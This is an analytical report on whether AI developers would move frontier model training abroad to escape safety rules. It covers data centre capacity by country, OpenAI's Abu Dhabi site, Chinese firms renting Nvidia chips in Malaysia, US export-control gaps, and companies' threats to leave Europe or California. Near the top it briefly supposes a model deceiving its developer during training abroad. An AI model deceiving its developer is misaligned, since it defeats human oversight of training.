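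The declaration contains nothing on safety in the sense of the Californian and European laws, such as testing models, reporting training runs or investigating AI systems that act against instructions. It mentions "misuse" of sensitive technologies that could threaten national security, which might include using a model to design a weapon. But the signatories only affirm a shared understanding and agree to set up working groups. One proposed group would deal with AI security and resilience and could take up the protection of training sites. Another would cover "pro-innovation policy frameworks". That fits a June 2026 Pax Silica declaration that, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), committed its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the initiative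 non-binding and unfocused.

If an intruder copied the San Francisco company's weights in Abu Dhabi, the US government could cite the declaration when asking the UAE for help, but couldn't require it. The declaration wouldn't call for either government to act if the model deceived its developer during training there.

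## Where developers build training sites and why

Most of the computing power suited to frontier training is still in the United States, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a US developer training a frontier model abroad. However, US developers are building abroad, and their largest foreign project, in Abu Dhabi, will be big enough for frontier training. Analysts attribute these choices mainly to how soon a site can get electricity, along with the host's funding and the location of users. They rarely mention safety rules, although a company that wanted to avoid a rule would have little reason to say so.

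### Clusters by country

In the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) dataset, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of AI clusters in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. US clusters had the combined performance of 850,000 H100s, 17 times the European Union's total. The dataset counts each cluster in the country where it is located, whoever owns it, which is the right measure for a question about training sites. It covers only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity, so one large addition could shift the figures, but the researchers checked the country shares against other data and consider them broadly representative. China's share seemed to reach about 40 percent in early 2022 and then fall, though the researchers could not tell whether this happened or gaps in the data produced it.

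By December 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves. The five largest are all in the United States.

| Site | Main user or owner | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic, at an Amazon site | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI, at an Oracle site | 824 MW |
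| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW |

These five sites have 28 percent of the total. Epoch's 2026 overview doesn't break the total down by country, so the most recent estimates of national shares date from 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) still uses the 2025 estimate of 75 percent for the United States.

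Epoch finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its researchers then count the cooling units outside the buildings, because the heat that a data centre must remove shows how much power its computers draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Where they can, the researchers compare the result with permits for backup generators and with company statements. For Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

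Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the figure could be from 30 to 79 percent. The database misses many sites below 100 megawatts, and Epoch's cooling-based method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans. Most of the listed sites are American, but Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the coverage, so counting entries would give misleading national shares. The most serious gap for judging whether developers would move training abroad is that Epoch often doesn't know who uses a data centre, because developers keep many rental agreements secret.

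Rankings that mix planned and finished sites can greatly overstate a country's computing power. Voronoi (2025) puts the Emirates second in the world, with the equivalent of more than 23 million H100s, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the entire world's capacity at 17.1 million. The Emirati figure probably includes planned sites. An older Epoch AI table lists two projects there, one of about 20 million H100s planned for 2030 and one of about 2.5 million planned for 2029. Epoch AI describes these figures as very rough guesses from the announced power.

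### What US developers have abroad

The most important foreign site is Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI on the Abu Dhabi campus. According to Converge Digest, G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and the partners planned to finish the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction on November 23, 2026, and projected that it would reach one gigawatt in early 2028 at a cost of $37.9 billion.

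The table separates sites that work from sites that companies have only promised.

| Site | User | Size | Status | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | 1,000 MW planned | Under construction in November 2026 | Partners announced it for low-latency inference and scientific work |
| CoreWeave, southern Norway | Possibly OpenAI | 42 MW | Operating since July 2025 | Unknown |
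| Amazon cloud sites in the Gulf | Amazon's cloud customers | Not public | Operating before Iranian strikes damaged three of them in March 2026 | Cloud services, with no known frontier training |
| Google, Finland | Google | €13 billion over two years, partly for clean energy | Announced | Not stated |

The Norwegian entry comes from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's records and marks OpenAI's use of the site as "speculative". OpenAI also announced Stargate sites in Norway and Britain in 2025.

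Whether a site is big enough for training matters more than what its developer says it is for. The CoreWeave cluster in Norway is equivalent to about 51,000 H100s and would need around 200 days to repeat Grok 4's training, even with no other customers. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s, could do it in a week. If chips at Stargate UAE arrive in proportion to power, its first 200 megawatts would support the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s, which could do it in less than a month.

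The first phase in Abu Dhabi would thus be large enough to train a leading model of 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the largest site in early 2028 would be around 3.5 gigawatts, more than three times the size of the finished Stargate UAE. OpenAI would then have to choose between its largest American site and a smaller Emirati one for its biggest training run, unless it linked several sites.

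The evidence that frontier training has stayed in the United States is indirect. The five largest sites are American, and the foreign sites known to serve US developers are small, unfinished or built for cloud customers, so it is unlikely, though possible, that US developers have trained a frontier model abroad. Google has said that it trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but not where they were. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Experiments and later stages of training need far fewer chips in one place and leave no public trace, so developers could also have run those abroad.

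### The reasons for choosing a site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. The model estimates a site's value over twelve years from construction costs, chips, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time it takes to start operating. They then changed one input at a time to see how much each change would reduce the American site's value of roughly $10 billion.

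| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costing twice as much | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| A hot climate, which requires more cooling | $60 million |

Delay is so expensive because the company loses revenue and earns nothing on the money it has already spent on the site. A developer also trains its next model later and may lose customers to rivals. The price of electricity matters less than people often assume, because most of the cost is chips and other computing equipment, whose prices are similar everywhere. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", referring to its availability, regardless of price.

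Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects take 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, the fastest country in their ranking, and 24 in the United States, the second fastest. Their estimates are 34 months for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. The American figure assumes a favourable state such as Texas, and all the figures leave out the search for land and the early permits. The researchers also had to rely mostly on public data and announced schedules, which often slip. They consider the ranking more reliable than any single figure, and they note that the 100 megawatts they modelled is no longer frontier scale.

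If the cost of delay rose in proportion to a site's size, a year's delay would cost a gigawatt site about $5.4 billion, well above the $2 billion assumed in the earlier comparison between Texas and a site abroad. In that comparison, testing ten training runs before release cost $800 million, less than two months of delay would cost at the higher rate. A developer that avoided every testing rule by building in a slower country would still lose money if the move delayed the site by two months or more.

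Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds factors that are hard to put into a financial model. Gulf governments offer investment, cheap energy and permissive siting rules, and sites near users suit inference. If a country requires companies to store its citizens' data within its borders, a developer may have to build there to serve them. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funds the Brookings project, and Google builds abroad, but the paper focuses more on the dangers of foreign sites than on their advantages.

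The Brookings paper treats the host country's laws mainly as a risk. A foreign government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Once a developer depends on a site, the host can also use the site as leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

Neither the financial model nor the Brookings paper treats AI safety rules as a reason to build in one country rather than another. The "permissive siting regulation" in the Gulf concerns land and construction, and a country could approve a data centre quickly and still test every model trained there. Companies raise rules on training when they lobby, as OpenAI did in its response to the British copyright consultation, but that response did not explain where OpenAI had built.

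The closest example of a developer choosing a site to avoid a rule is from the United States and concerns pollution. xAI put gas turbines for its Memphis data centres across the state line in Mississippi, and TechSpot reports, citing Epoch, that faster regulatory approval may have been the reason. If so, this was jurisdictional arbitrage, but xAI moved only the power supply a short distance and kept the computers in Tennessee. The aim would also have been to get electricity sooner, so the rule mattered because of the delay it caused.

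### What pushes projects out of the United States

The grid is the main obstacle. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a new power source in the United States took an average of five years to connect in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. In 2024, projects larger than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval and another 35 months to start operating. Transformers, which change the voltage, take more than two years to arrive on average and sometimes five. Developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas turbines or solar plants next to the data centre, but this also depends on scarce equipment. Brookings still considers the United States one of the fastest countries for getting power.

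Local opposition adds to the delay. Residents object to how much electricity and water data centres use and how few jobs they create. Some counties have stopped approving new data centres, and Brookings reports that bills for statewide moratoria are advancing with bipartisan support. Some governors also want new taxes on data centres' energy use. The Korea Times' *Trump vows 'tremendous tax' for US firms building data centers* describes blocked municipal permits as a bottleneck for the industry.

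AP reports that anger over data centres and electricity prices helped elect a wave of Democrats in November 2026 who had promised to restrict data centres. Companies have responded by promising to accept fewer tax breaks, keep fewer secrets and pay host communities more.

Local and state obstacles to construction don't necessarily send a project abroad. A company that cannot build in one county can try another, and one that faces a statewide moratorium can go to Texas, where Epoch covers 15 sites, more than in any other state. Only a nationwide power shortage or a federal moratorium would rule out these alternatives. Even then, a developer that went to Finland would be leaving because it couldn't build in the United States, not to avoid safety rules.

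### What pulls them back

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. The strikes weakened buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran's military has also threatened Stargate UAE.

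Data centres are hard to protect because they are large and easy to find, and they depend on transformers and cooling systems that a single drone can disable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. The war also disrupted the Emirati ports that receive construction materials and made it harder to recruit engineers.

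In one model, without the regional war, an Emirati site would be worth 3.5 percent more than an American one. A short war that delayed construction by six months would make it worth 1.7 percent less than the American site. A longer war that delayed construction by a year would drop the Emirates to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States. These scenarios rest on rough guesses about insurance and shipping, but they suggest the Gulf's advantage is small enough for a regional conflict to erase.

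OpenAI's partners were still building the Abu Dhabi site nearly nine months after the strikes. Since the strikes, Washington has eased restrictions on chip exports to the Emirates, but President Trump has threatened a tax on data centres abroad. A developer deciding where to build in late 2026 therefore had to weigh the speed of building abroad against the risk of war and a possible tax.

### Why sites don't reveal motives

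The United Arab Emirates leads the Carnegie ranking on speed and, as of 2025, had no general AI law, so a developer building a new cluster in Abu Dhabi could be seeking quick access to power or light rules.

The locations of American sites are also weak evidence that developers are avoiding safety laws. Epoch covers the most sites in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa, none of which has enacted a safety law for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have such laws, but a San Francisco company gains nothing under California's SB 53 by training in Texas. xAI's first Memphis cluster had also been running for more than a year before SB 53 passed.

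The timing of a site's announcement is better evidence of a developer's motives than the site's location. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, four months after President Trump revoked the federal duty to report large training runs and four months before California's governor signed SB 53. No American safety law for frontier training was in force at the time. OpenAI might have anticipated stricter rules, but it would have been investing abroad to avoid laws that legislators had not yet passed and that would probably apply to its training there too.

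A move abroad would be much stronger evidence of avoiding safety rules if it came soon after a new rule and neither power nor price explained it. Suppose Congress let officials inspect any US data centre that hosts a frontier training run. A San Francisco company then cancels a site in Texas and builds one in a country with no AI rules, where construction takes 42 months instead of 24. In the Carnegie model, the extra 18 months would cost $877 million per 100 megawatts, so the company must expect some other benefit worth at least that much.

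That benefit could be a subsidy or access to new customers rather than an escape from inspection. An investigator would check what the host country paid, whether the company also moved inference there to serve local users, and whether developers not covered by the American rule were building there too. If the host paid nothing, the company moved only its training, and exempt developers were not building there, avoiding the rule would be the most plausible explanation.

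This test works only for new buildings. A developer with sites in both Texas and Abu Dhabi could move a training run from one to the other without building anything. Epoch's satellite images would show the same two buildings, and suppliers' reports to BIS list only chips. Evidence of such a move would have to come from the company, its cloud provider or an employee.

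## Chinese developers' move to data centres in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies are the closest real example of developers moving training abroad because of a rule. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so since at least 2024 some Chinese developers have rented them in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. These developers were avoiding a foreign government's restriction on hardware, so the case is better evidence of how quickly training can move than of whether a safety rule would make it move.

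### What insiders told reporters

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia (republished in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). The claim rests on two unnamed people with direct knowledge, and neither company answered the newspaper's questions. Chinese companies typically leased sites that non-Chinese firms owned and operated.

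A Wall Street Journal report from June 2025, republished by Mint as *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, describes how one unnamed developer did this. In March 2025 four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. The company had rented about 300 servers. Its staff had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, because they expected big changes to be hard after they left. The engineers flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

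The company also tried not to be noticed. It had first used the site in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to switch to a Malaysian entity, so it registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The engineers split the drives between four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. They may have doubted that the arrangement was legal, or only feared losing the lease.

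The Financial Times' sources said that offshore training rose steadily after April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China. But the Malaysian case began nine months earlier, and in January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. The H20 was also a weak training chip, with about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power, and was better suited to inference, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Chinese companies had lost access to the stronger training chips in 2022 and 2023, so the April restriction probably accelerated a move that the earlier restrictions had started.

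### How much computing they rented

The deals that reporters have documented are each small by frontier standards. The table compares them with Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours for training Grok 4. It counts each Malaysian server as eight H100s and each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, as 2.5 H100s.

| Rented capacity | Chips | Time needed to repeat Grok 4's training |
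|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer in Malaysia, 2025 | About 2,400 | Nearly 12 years |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, in Indonesia, 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Nearly 5 years |
| Tencent, from a Japanese cloud provider, December 2025 | 15,000 B200s | 9 months |
| All rented clusters suited to frontier training, November 2026 | Equivalent of 1.2 million H100s | 9 days, if they formed one cluster |

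The figures for INF Tech and Tencent come from Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). Tan judges that INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates the total in the last row, which is about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier training. Rented chips of all kinds make up about a fifth of China's total computing power. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A company with a large share of one of the Johor sites could train a frontier model there.

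These totals are uncertain. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated the rented share at more than a third of all Chinese computing, but lowered it after building a new model. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected a share of 24 percent by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Researchers often don't know who the tenants are. The investment bank Natixis estimated that 32 percent of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, but the share would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese (The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026)).

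Chinese developers do not use all of this capacity for training. Alibaba and ByteDance also use Southeast Asian sites to serve customers outside China, and ByteDance may use some of its chips there to recommend videos to TikTok users.

### What stayed in China

Most Chinese computing stayed in China, including a growing share of inference, which companies increasingly run on Chinese chips. Training on clients' private data also stayed because Chinese law doesn't let companies take such data out of the country, industry insiders told the Financial Times. If a Chinese company wants Alibaba to customise a model with its records, Alibaba has to do it in China on whatever chips it has there. Companies could use the chips covered by the American rule in Johor, but they couldn't take this data with them.

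The Financial Times' sources named DeepSeek as an exception because it trained in China, having bought many Nvidia chips before the bans. A later analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, casts some doubt on this. He found in November 2026 that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers had built their latest models with Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The United States has never allowed sales of those chips to China, so the developers must have rented or smuggled them. If DeepSeek's chips were smuggled, it could still have done all its training in China.

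### Why renting looked lawful

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip rules. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't specify whether a chip is "for" a company that only rents time on it. A customer who rents a chip in Johor never receives it, and BIS had advised for years that selling computing power over a network was outside its rules.

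The AI Diffusion Rule could have closed the gap if the Trump administration had kept it. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls under Biden, told the Wall Street Journal that foreign buyers would have had to accept security conditions, which might have included a ban on Chinese users. In May 2026 Tan still described the rentals as "perfectly legal", including those in data centres inside the United States.

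When BIS issued its remote access rule in November 2026, it also reinterpreted "for an entity" in the old rule as having covered rentals since 2023, at least where a Chinese company is the data centre's main user (National Law Review, 2026). Landlords and chip suppliers who relied on the earlier advice may therefore have broken the law without knowing it. Earlier that month, Nvidia had told data centres that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. This requirement fits a test based on the main user, though Nvidia may have had other reasons for it.

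| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the restrictions to chips sent elsewhere "for an entity" based in China |
| July 2024 | A Chinese developer uses a Malaysian data centre, the earliest case with a firm date |
| April 2025 | Washington moves to restrict the H20 |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the AI Diffusion Rule |
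| November 2025 | The Financial Times reports that Alibaba and ByteDance are training abroad |
| January 2026 | The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act |
| November 19, 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect |

The gap lasted about three years from the October 2023 rule and 19 months from the H20 restriction. Officials knew about it for much of that time. Kendler called remote access something "we were consistently concerned about". Tan suggests that Washington had reasons to wait, because the rentals earned money for American companies, might have let US intelligence watch Chinese developers, and gave the government a threat it could use only once. A House bill to close the gap stalled in the Senate in 2024, and its successor had not become law when BIS acted.

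The rule may not fully close the gap. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it firmly, and Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States. Intermediaries can also hide the real tenant's identity. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and serves Chinese customers, is under criminal investigation.

### Beijing's attitude

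China's government did not try to stop the rentals, and may have encouraged them by ordering domestic companies to stop using foreign hardware to develop models (Lee, *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs*). A company that wanted to train on Nvidia chips then faced obstacles from both the Chinese and US governments at home, and fewer in Johor. When the remote access rule came out, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction" and of infringing Chinese companies' rights (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*).

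Beijing has objected strongly when technology or people leave China permanently. When Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta, the Chinese government demanded that Meta undo the deal. Officials also began requiring some leading AI researchers and executives to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. That could make it harder to send senior engineers to Malaysia carrying hard drives.

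In October 2026 China's commerce ministry went further and proposed export controls on advanced AI models. The draft would cover models that rank among the world's top ten, as well as models with at least 2 trillion parameters trained on "important data". Deploying a covered model overseas would count as exporting technology, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. Companies could get automatic licences for foreign sites they own, but Alibaba and ByteDance have mostly rented theirs, so they might need to wait for approval. It isn't clear whether the draft would apply to a model that a Chinese company trained from scratch in Malaysia. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect the day the ministry published the draft.

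Training in Johor did not free Alibaba and ByteDance from China's content controls and licensing regime, the Chinese rules that most resemble a safety law. Both companies kept their Chinese customers, and the rules still applied to the AI services they offered in China.

### How quickly training can move

The unnamed developer needed a few months to prepare a run in Malaysia, which suggests that developers can move modest training runs abroad within months if someone there already has chips to rent. But the developer had used the site before, so its first run there may have taken longer to arrange.

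Frontier-scale training could not have moved that fast, because the capacity had to be built first. Malaysia added about three gigawatts of data centres over several years, according to Patel. ChinaTalk counts chips equal to about 700,000 H100s that came into service in Johor and in Batam, Indonesia, between January and October 2026, probably for Chinese tenants. Landlords and their lenders, rather than the Chinese companies, paid for most of this construction in advance because they expected Chinese demand to last.

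Alibaba and ByteDance applied for export licences to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision, according to ChinaTalk. Those chips would have nearly as much computing power as all the frontier clusters that Chinese companies, including these two, were renting. Until BIS changed its rules, the companies could use such chips freely if they rented them from another company.

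A safety law that applied only to chips in the United States would have the same weakness, because a developer could rent chips abroad and bring the weights home on a few hard drives. Closing that gap could take years. The US government needed about three years to stop a strategic rival from renting American chips, even though both parties supported that goal. It might act more slowly against American companies whose foreign sites earn money for the United States.

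### What American developers would face

The Chinese companies had far more to gain from moving than the San Francisco company would. They could not train on the best hardware without foreign chips, while the San Francisco company can buy the same chips for a site in Texas. In the earlier test of whether a move pays, avoiding the chip ban was worth nearly as much as a competitive model. Avoiding California's reporting duties would save at most a few million dollars per training run. The Chinese companies also gave up little by moving, because they rented the chips and kept their home market.

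The US government also has much more power over an American developer than it had over Alibaba, whose training in Johor it could influence only through the chips and the companies that handled them. The San Francisco company would still be subject to California's and Europe's laws if it moved its training to Johor. If Congress imposed reporting duties on American cloud providers, the duties would cover many foreign sites too. Weijers, Veld and Baker estimated that US companies operate 48 percent, by investment value, of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, though a developer could look for a site among the rest.

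An American developer would find the move easier in practice. It could send data over the networks it already uses, and it needs no licence to put chips in Malaysia if its supplier reports the shipments. The remote access rule may also give it a better choice of sites. Landlords in Johor who lose their Chinese tenants will need new ones quickly, because many have borrowed heavily. Natixis cites an estimate that a B200 cluster funded mostly by debt must be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. American companies are among the few customers who could fill those buildings without asking BIS for a licence.

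## Threats to leave, and what companies then did

An American developer could move a training run to Malaysia without much trouble, and AI companies have several times said or hinted that rules might drive them or others away. In every case below, the companies stayed. Their statements concerned leaving the European market, leaving California, or copyright, and none was a plain threat to train abroad to avoid a safety rule. Meta and Apple came closest to leaving when they kept some products out of Europe.

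### OpenAI in Europe, California and Britain

| Date | Speaker | Rule | Threat or warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Draft EU AI Act | OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply | He withdrew the threat two days later, and OpenAI stayed |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, in a letter | California's SB 1047 | Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state | The governor vetoed the bill, and OpenAI stayed |
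| 2025 | OpenAI, in submissions to governments | AI regulation and British copyright law | Development would move to places with little oversight | OpenAI announced a British data centre in September 2025 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI executives, in private talks | California's law on charities | The company might leave California | OpenAI denied any plan to go, then promised to stay |

On 24 May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would leave the EU if it could not. He feared the draft would class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk systems, which would face much heavier duties. He also told Reuters he had heard that legislators would pull the draft back. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, accused him of attempting blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans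 to leave.

Sam Altman dropped his threat to pull OpenAI out of the EU more than six months before negotiators agreed on the AI Act, so he did not wait for a concession. Legislators later gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. The final act does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk merely because someone could put it to a risky use, and Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied on this point in 2022. OpenAI stayed, which shows that it could accept the final text, but we can't tell what it would have done under the draft.

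SB 1047 would have required developers, before training the most expensive models, to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and lead people to leave California. Kwon did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters out of the state would not exempt it.

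Other developers disagreed with OpenAI. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although a month earlier he had announced that his companies X and SpaceX would move their headquarters to Texas because of a different California law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the prediction was never tested. He signed the lighter SB 53 a year later, and no frontier developer is known to have left the state because of it.

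OpenAI's submissions in 2025 were mostly about competition between countries. In March it told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes this alongside Google's claim that policy decisions would determine the outcome. OpenAI also told the British copyright consultation that the choice of a training site was strategic. In September, before Parliament had settled the copyright question, it announced a data centre in Britain. But the announcement commits OpenAI to little, and the partners intended the site mainly for running models, so it is not evidence of where OpenAI would train them.

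The Californian episode concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, not AI safety law. OpenAI began as a charity and needed the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a more conventional company. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that executives had discussed leaving the state if he opposed it. In October Bonta let the plan go ahead after winning several concessions, including a commitment to remain in California. Altman said publicly that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave.

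### Products withheld from Europe

Meta and Apple went further than OpenAI, since each kept working products from European customers.

| Date | Product | Rule the company blamed | Released in the EU later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Meta's AI assistant | Data protection law | Yes, in March 2025, with fewer features |
| June 2024 | Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Digital Markets Act | Yes, on iPhones and iPads from March 2025 |
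| June 2024 | Apple's iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac | Digital Markets Act | Not by September 2025 |
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama models that process images as well as text | Unpredictable regulation, mainly of data | No. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded EU residents and companies |

Neither Apple nor Meta was avoiding an AI safety rule. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open some features to competitors, and Apple argued that this would endanger users' privacy. Meta's dispute began when the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. European data protection law covers those posts wherever Meta processes them, so Meta could not have avoided the law by training in another country.

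Withholding a product is stronger evidence than a threat because the company gives something up. But the sacrifices were modest, since Apple kept selling iPhones in Europe without the new features and Meta kept selling advertising there. The Llama exclusion has lasted longer than Meta's others, and it probably cost the company least because Meta gives the model away. The licence also let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere had built with Llama.

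These cases make it more plausible that a developer would keep a new model out of Europe because of the AI Act. They provide little evidence about whether developers would move training, since neither company did, and holding a product back was cheaper and easier to reverse than moving a data centre.

### What a threat reveals

A company risks little by threatening to leave, so companies that are bluffing and companies that would really go have similar reasons to do it. Suppose 10 percent of companies would leave over a certain bill, and 90 percent of those would threaten to, as would 60 percent of the companies that would stay. A threat should then raise a legislator's estimate of the chance that the company will leave only from 10 to about 14 percent.

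A costly act is stronger evidence than a threat because a company that intends to stay would rarely pay for it. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of the companies that would leave would cancel a site under construction at home, but only 2 percent of those that would stay would do so. A cancellation should then raise the estimated chance that a company would leave from 10 percent to about 74 percent.

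Companies sometimes carry out these threats. In May 2020 Musk said he would move Tesla's headquarters out of California because a county health order had kept the company's factory there closed. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in December 2021 but kept making cars at the same California factory, where state and county rules still applied.

Public threats also don't reliably show which companies will leave. The Chinese developer that trained in Malaysia hid its role behind local companies and never announced what it was doing. A company planning to use a foreign site to avoid a rule would have similar reasons to stay silent, while one that wants a bill changed has to speak publicly. Counting threats therefore probably overstates how many companies would leave over a proposed law, and could still miss one that moved a training run without announcing it.

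### The case against loosening rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which is what makes such warnings persuasive. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects its three assumptions: that a short period of fast, unregulated development produces a lasting lead, that safety rules greatly slow innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country safer.

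The second assumption matters most to whether developers move abroad, because a developer has little reason to leave over a rule that costs little. Abiri argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that some companies find good governance speeds up their work. He also cites research on environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

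Investment in regulated markets is weak evidence about whether companies would leave, because these markets tend to be rich, with skilled staff and many customers, and companies may invest there despite the rules. The research on environmental rules is better evidence, since factories can move too, but it does not cover a rule that stops a company's main project for months.

Abiri challenges the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Such a short lead may matter little to a government, but it can matter a great deal to a company trying to win customers from a rival a few weeks behind. His argument gives governments a good reason not to loosen rules for the sake of the race, but it doesn't settle whether a particular developer would gain by escaping them.

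### Developers ask for federal rules

By the middle of 2026 several developers were asking the federal government to regulate them. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on AI policy, together with the company's proposal for legislation on testing frontier models. That month the government's export order kept two Anthropic models out of use for about two weeks, and officials managed the launch of a new OpenAI model. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives who had supported deregulation then told Politico that this improvised oversight was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. They were objecting to its unpredictability, which a statute could reduce. Moving abroad might not help, because export law also applies to American models overseas.

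Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Public agreement is as easy as threatening to leave, and it is similarly weak evidence of what a company will do, since a company can support the general idea and still fight the bill that follows.

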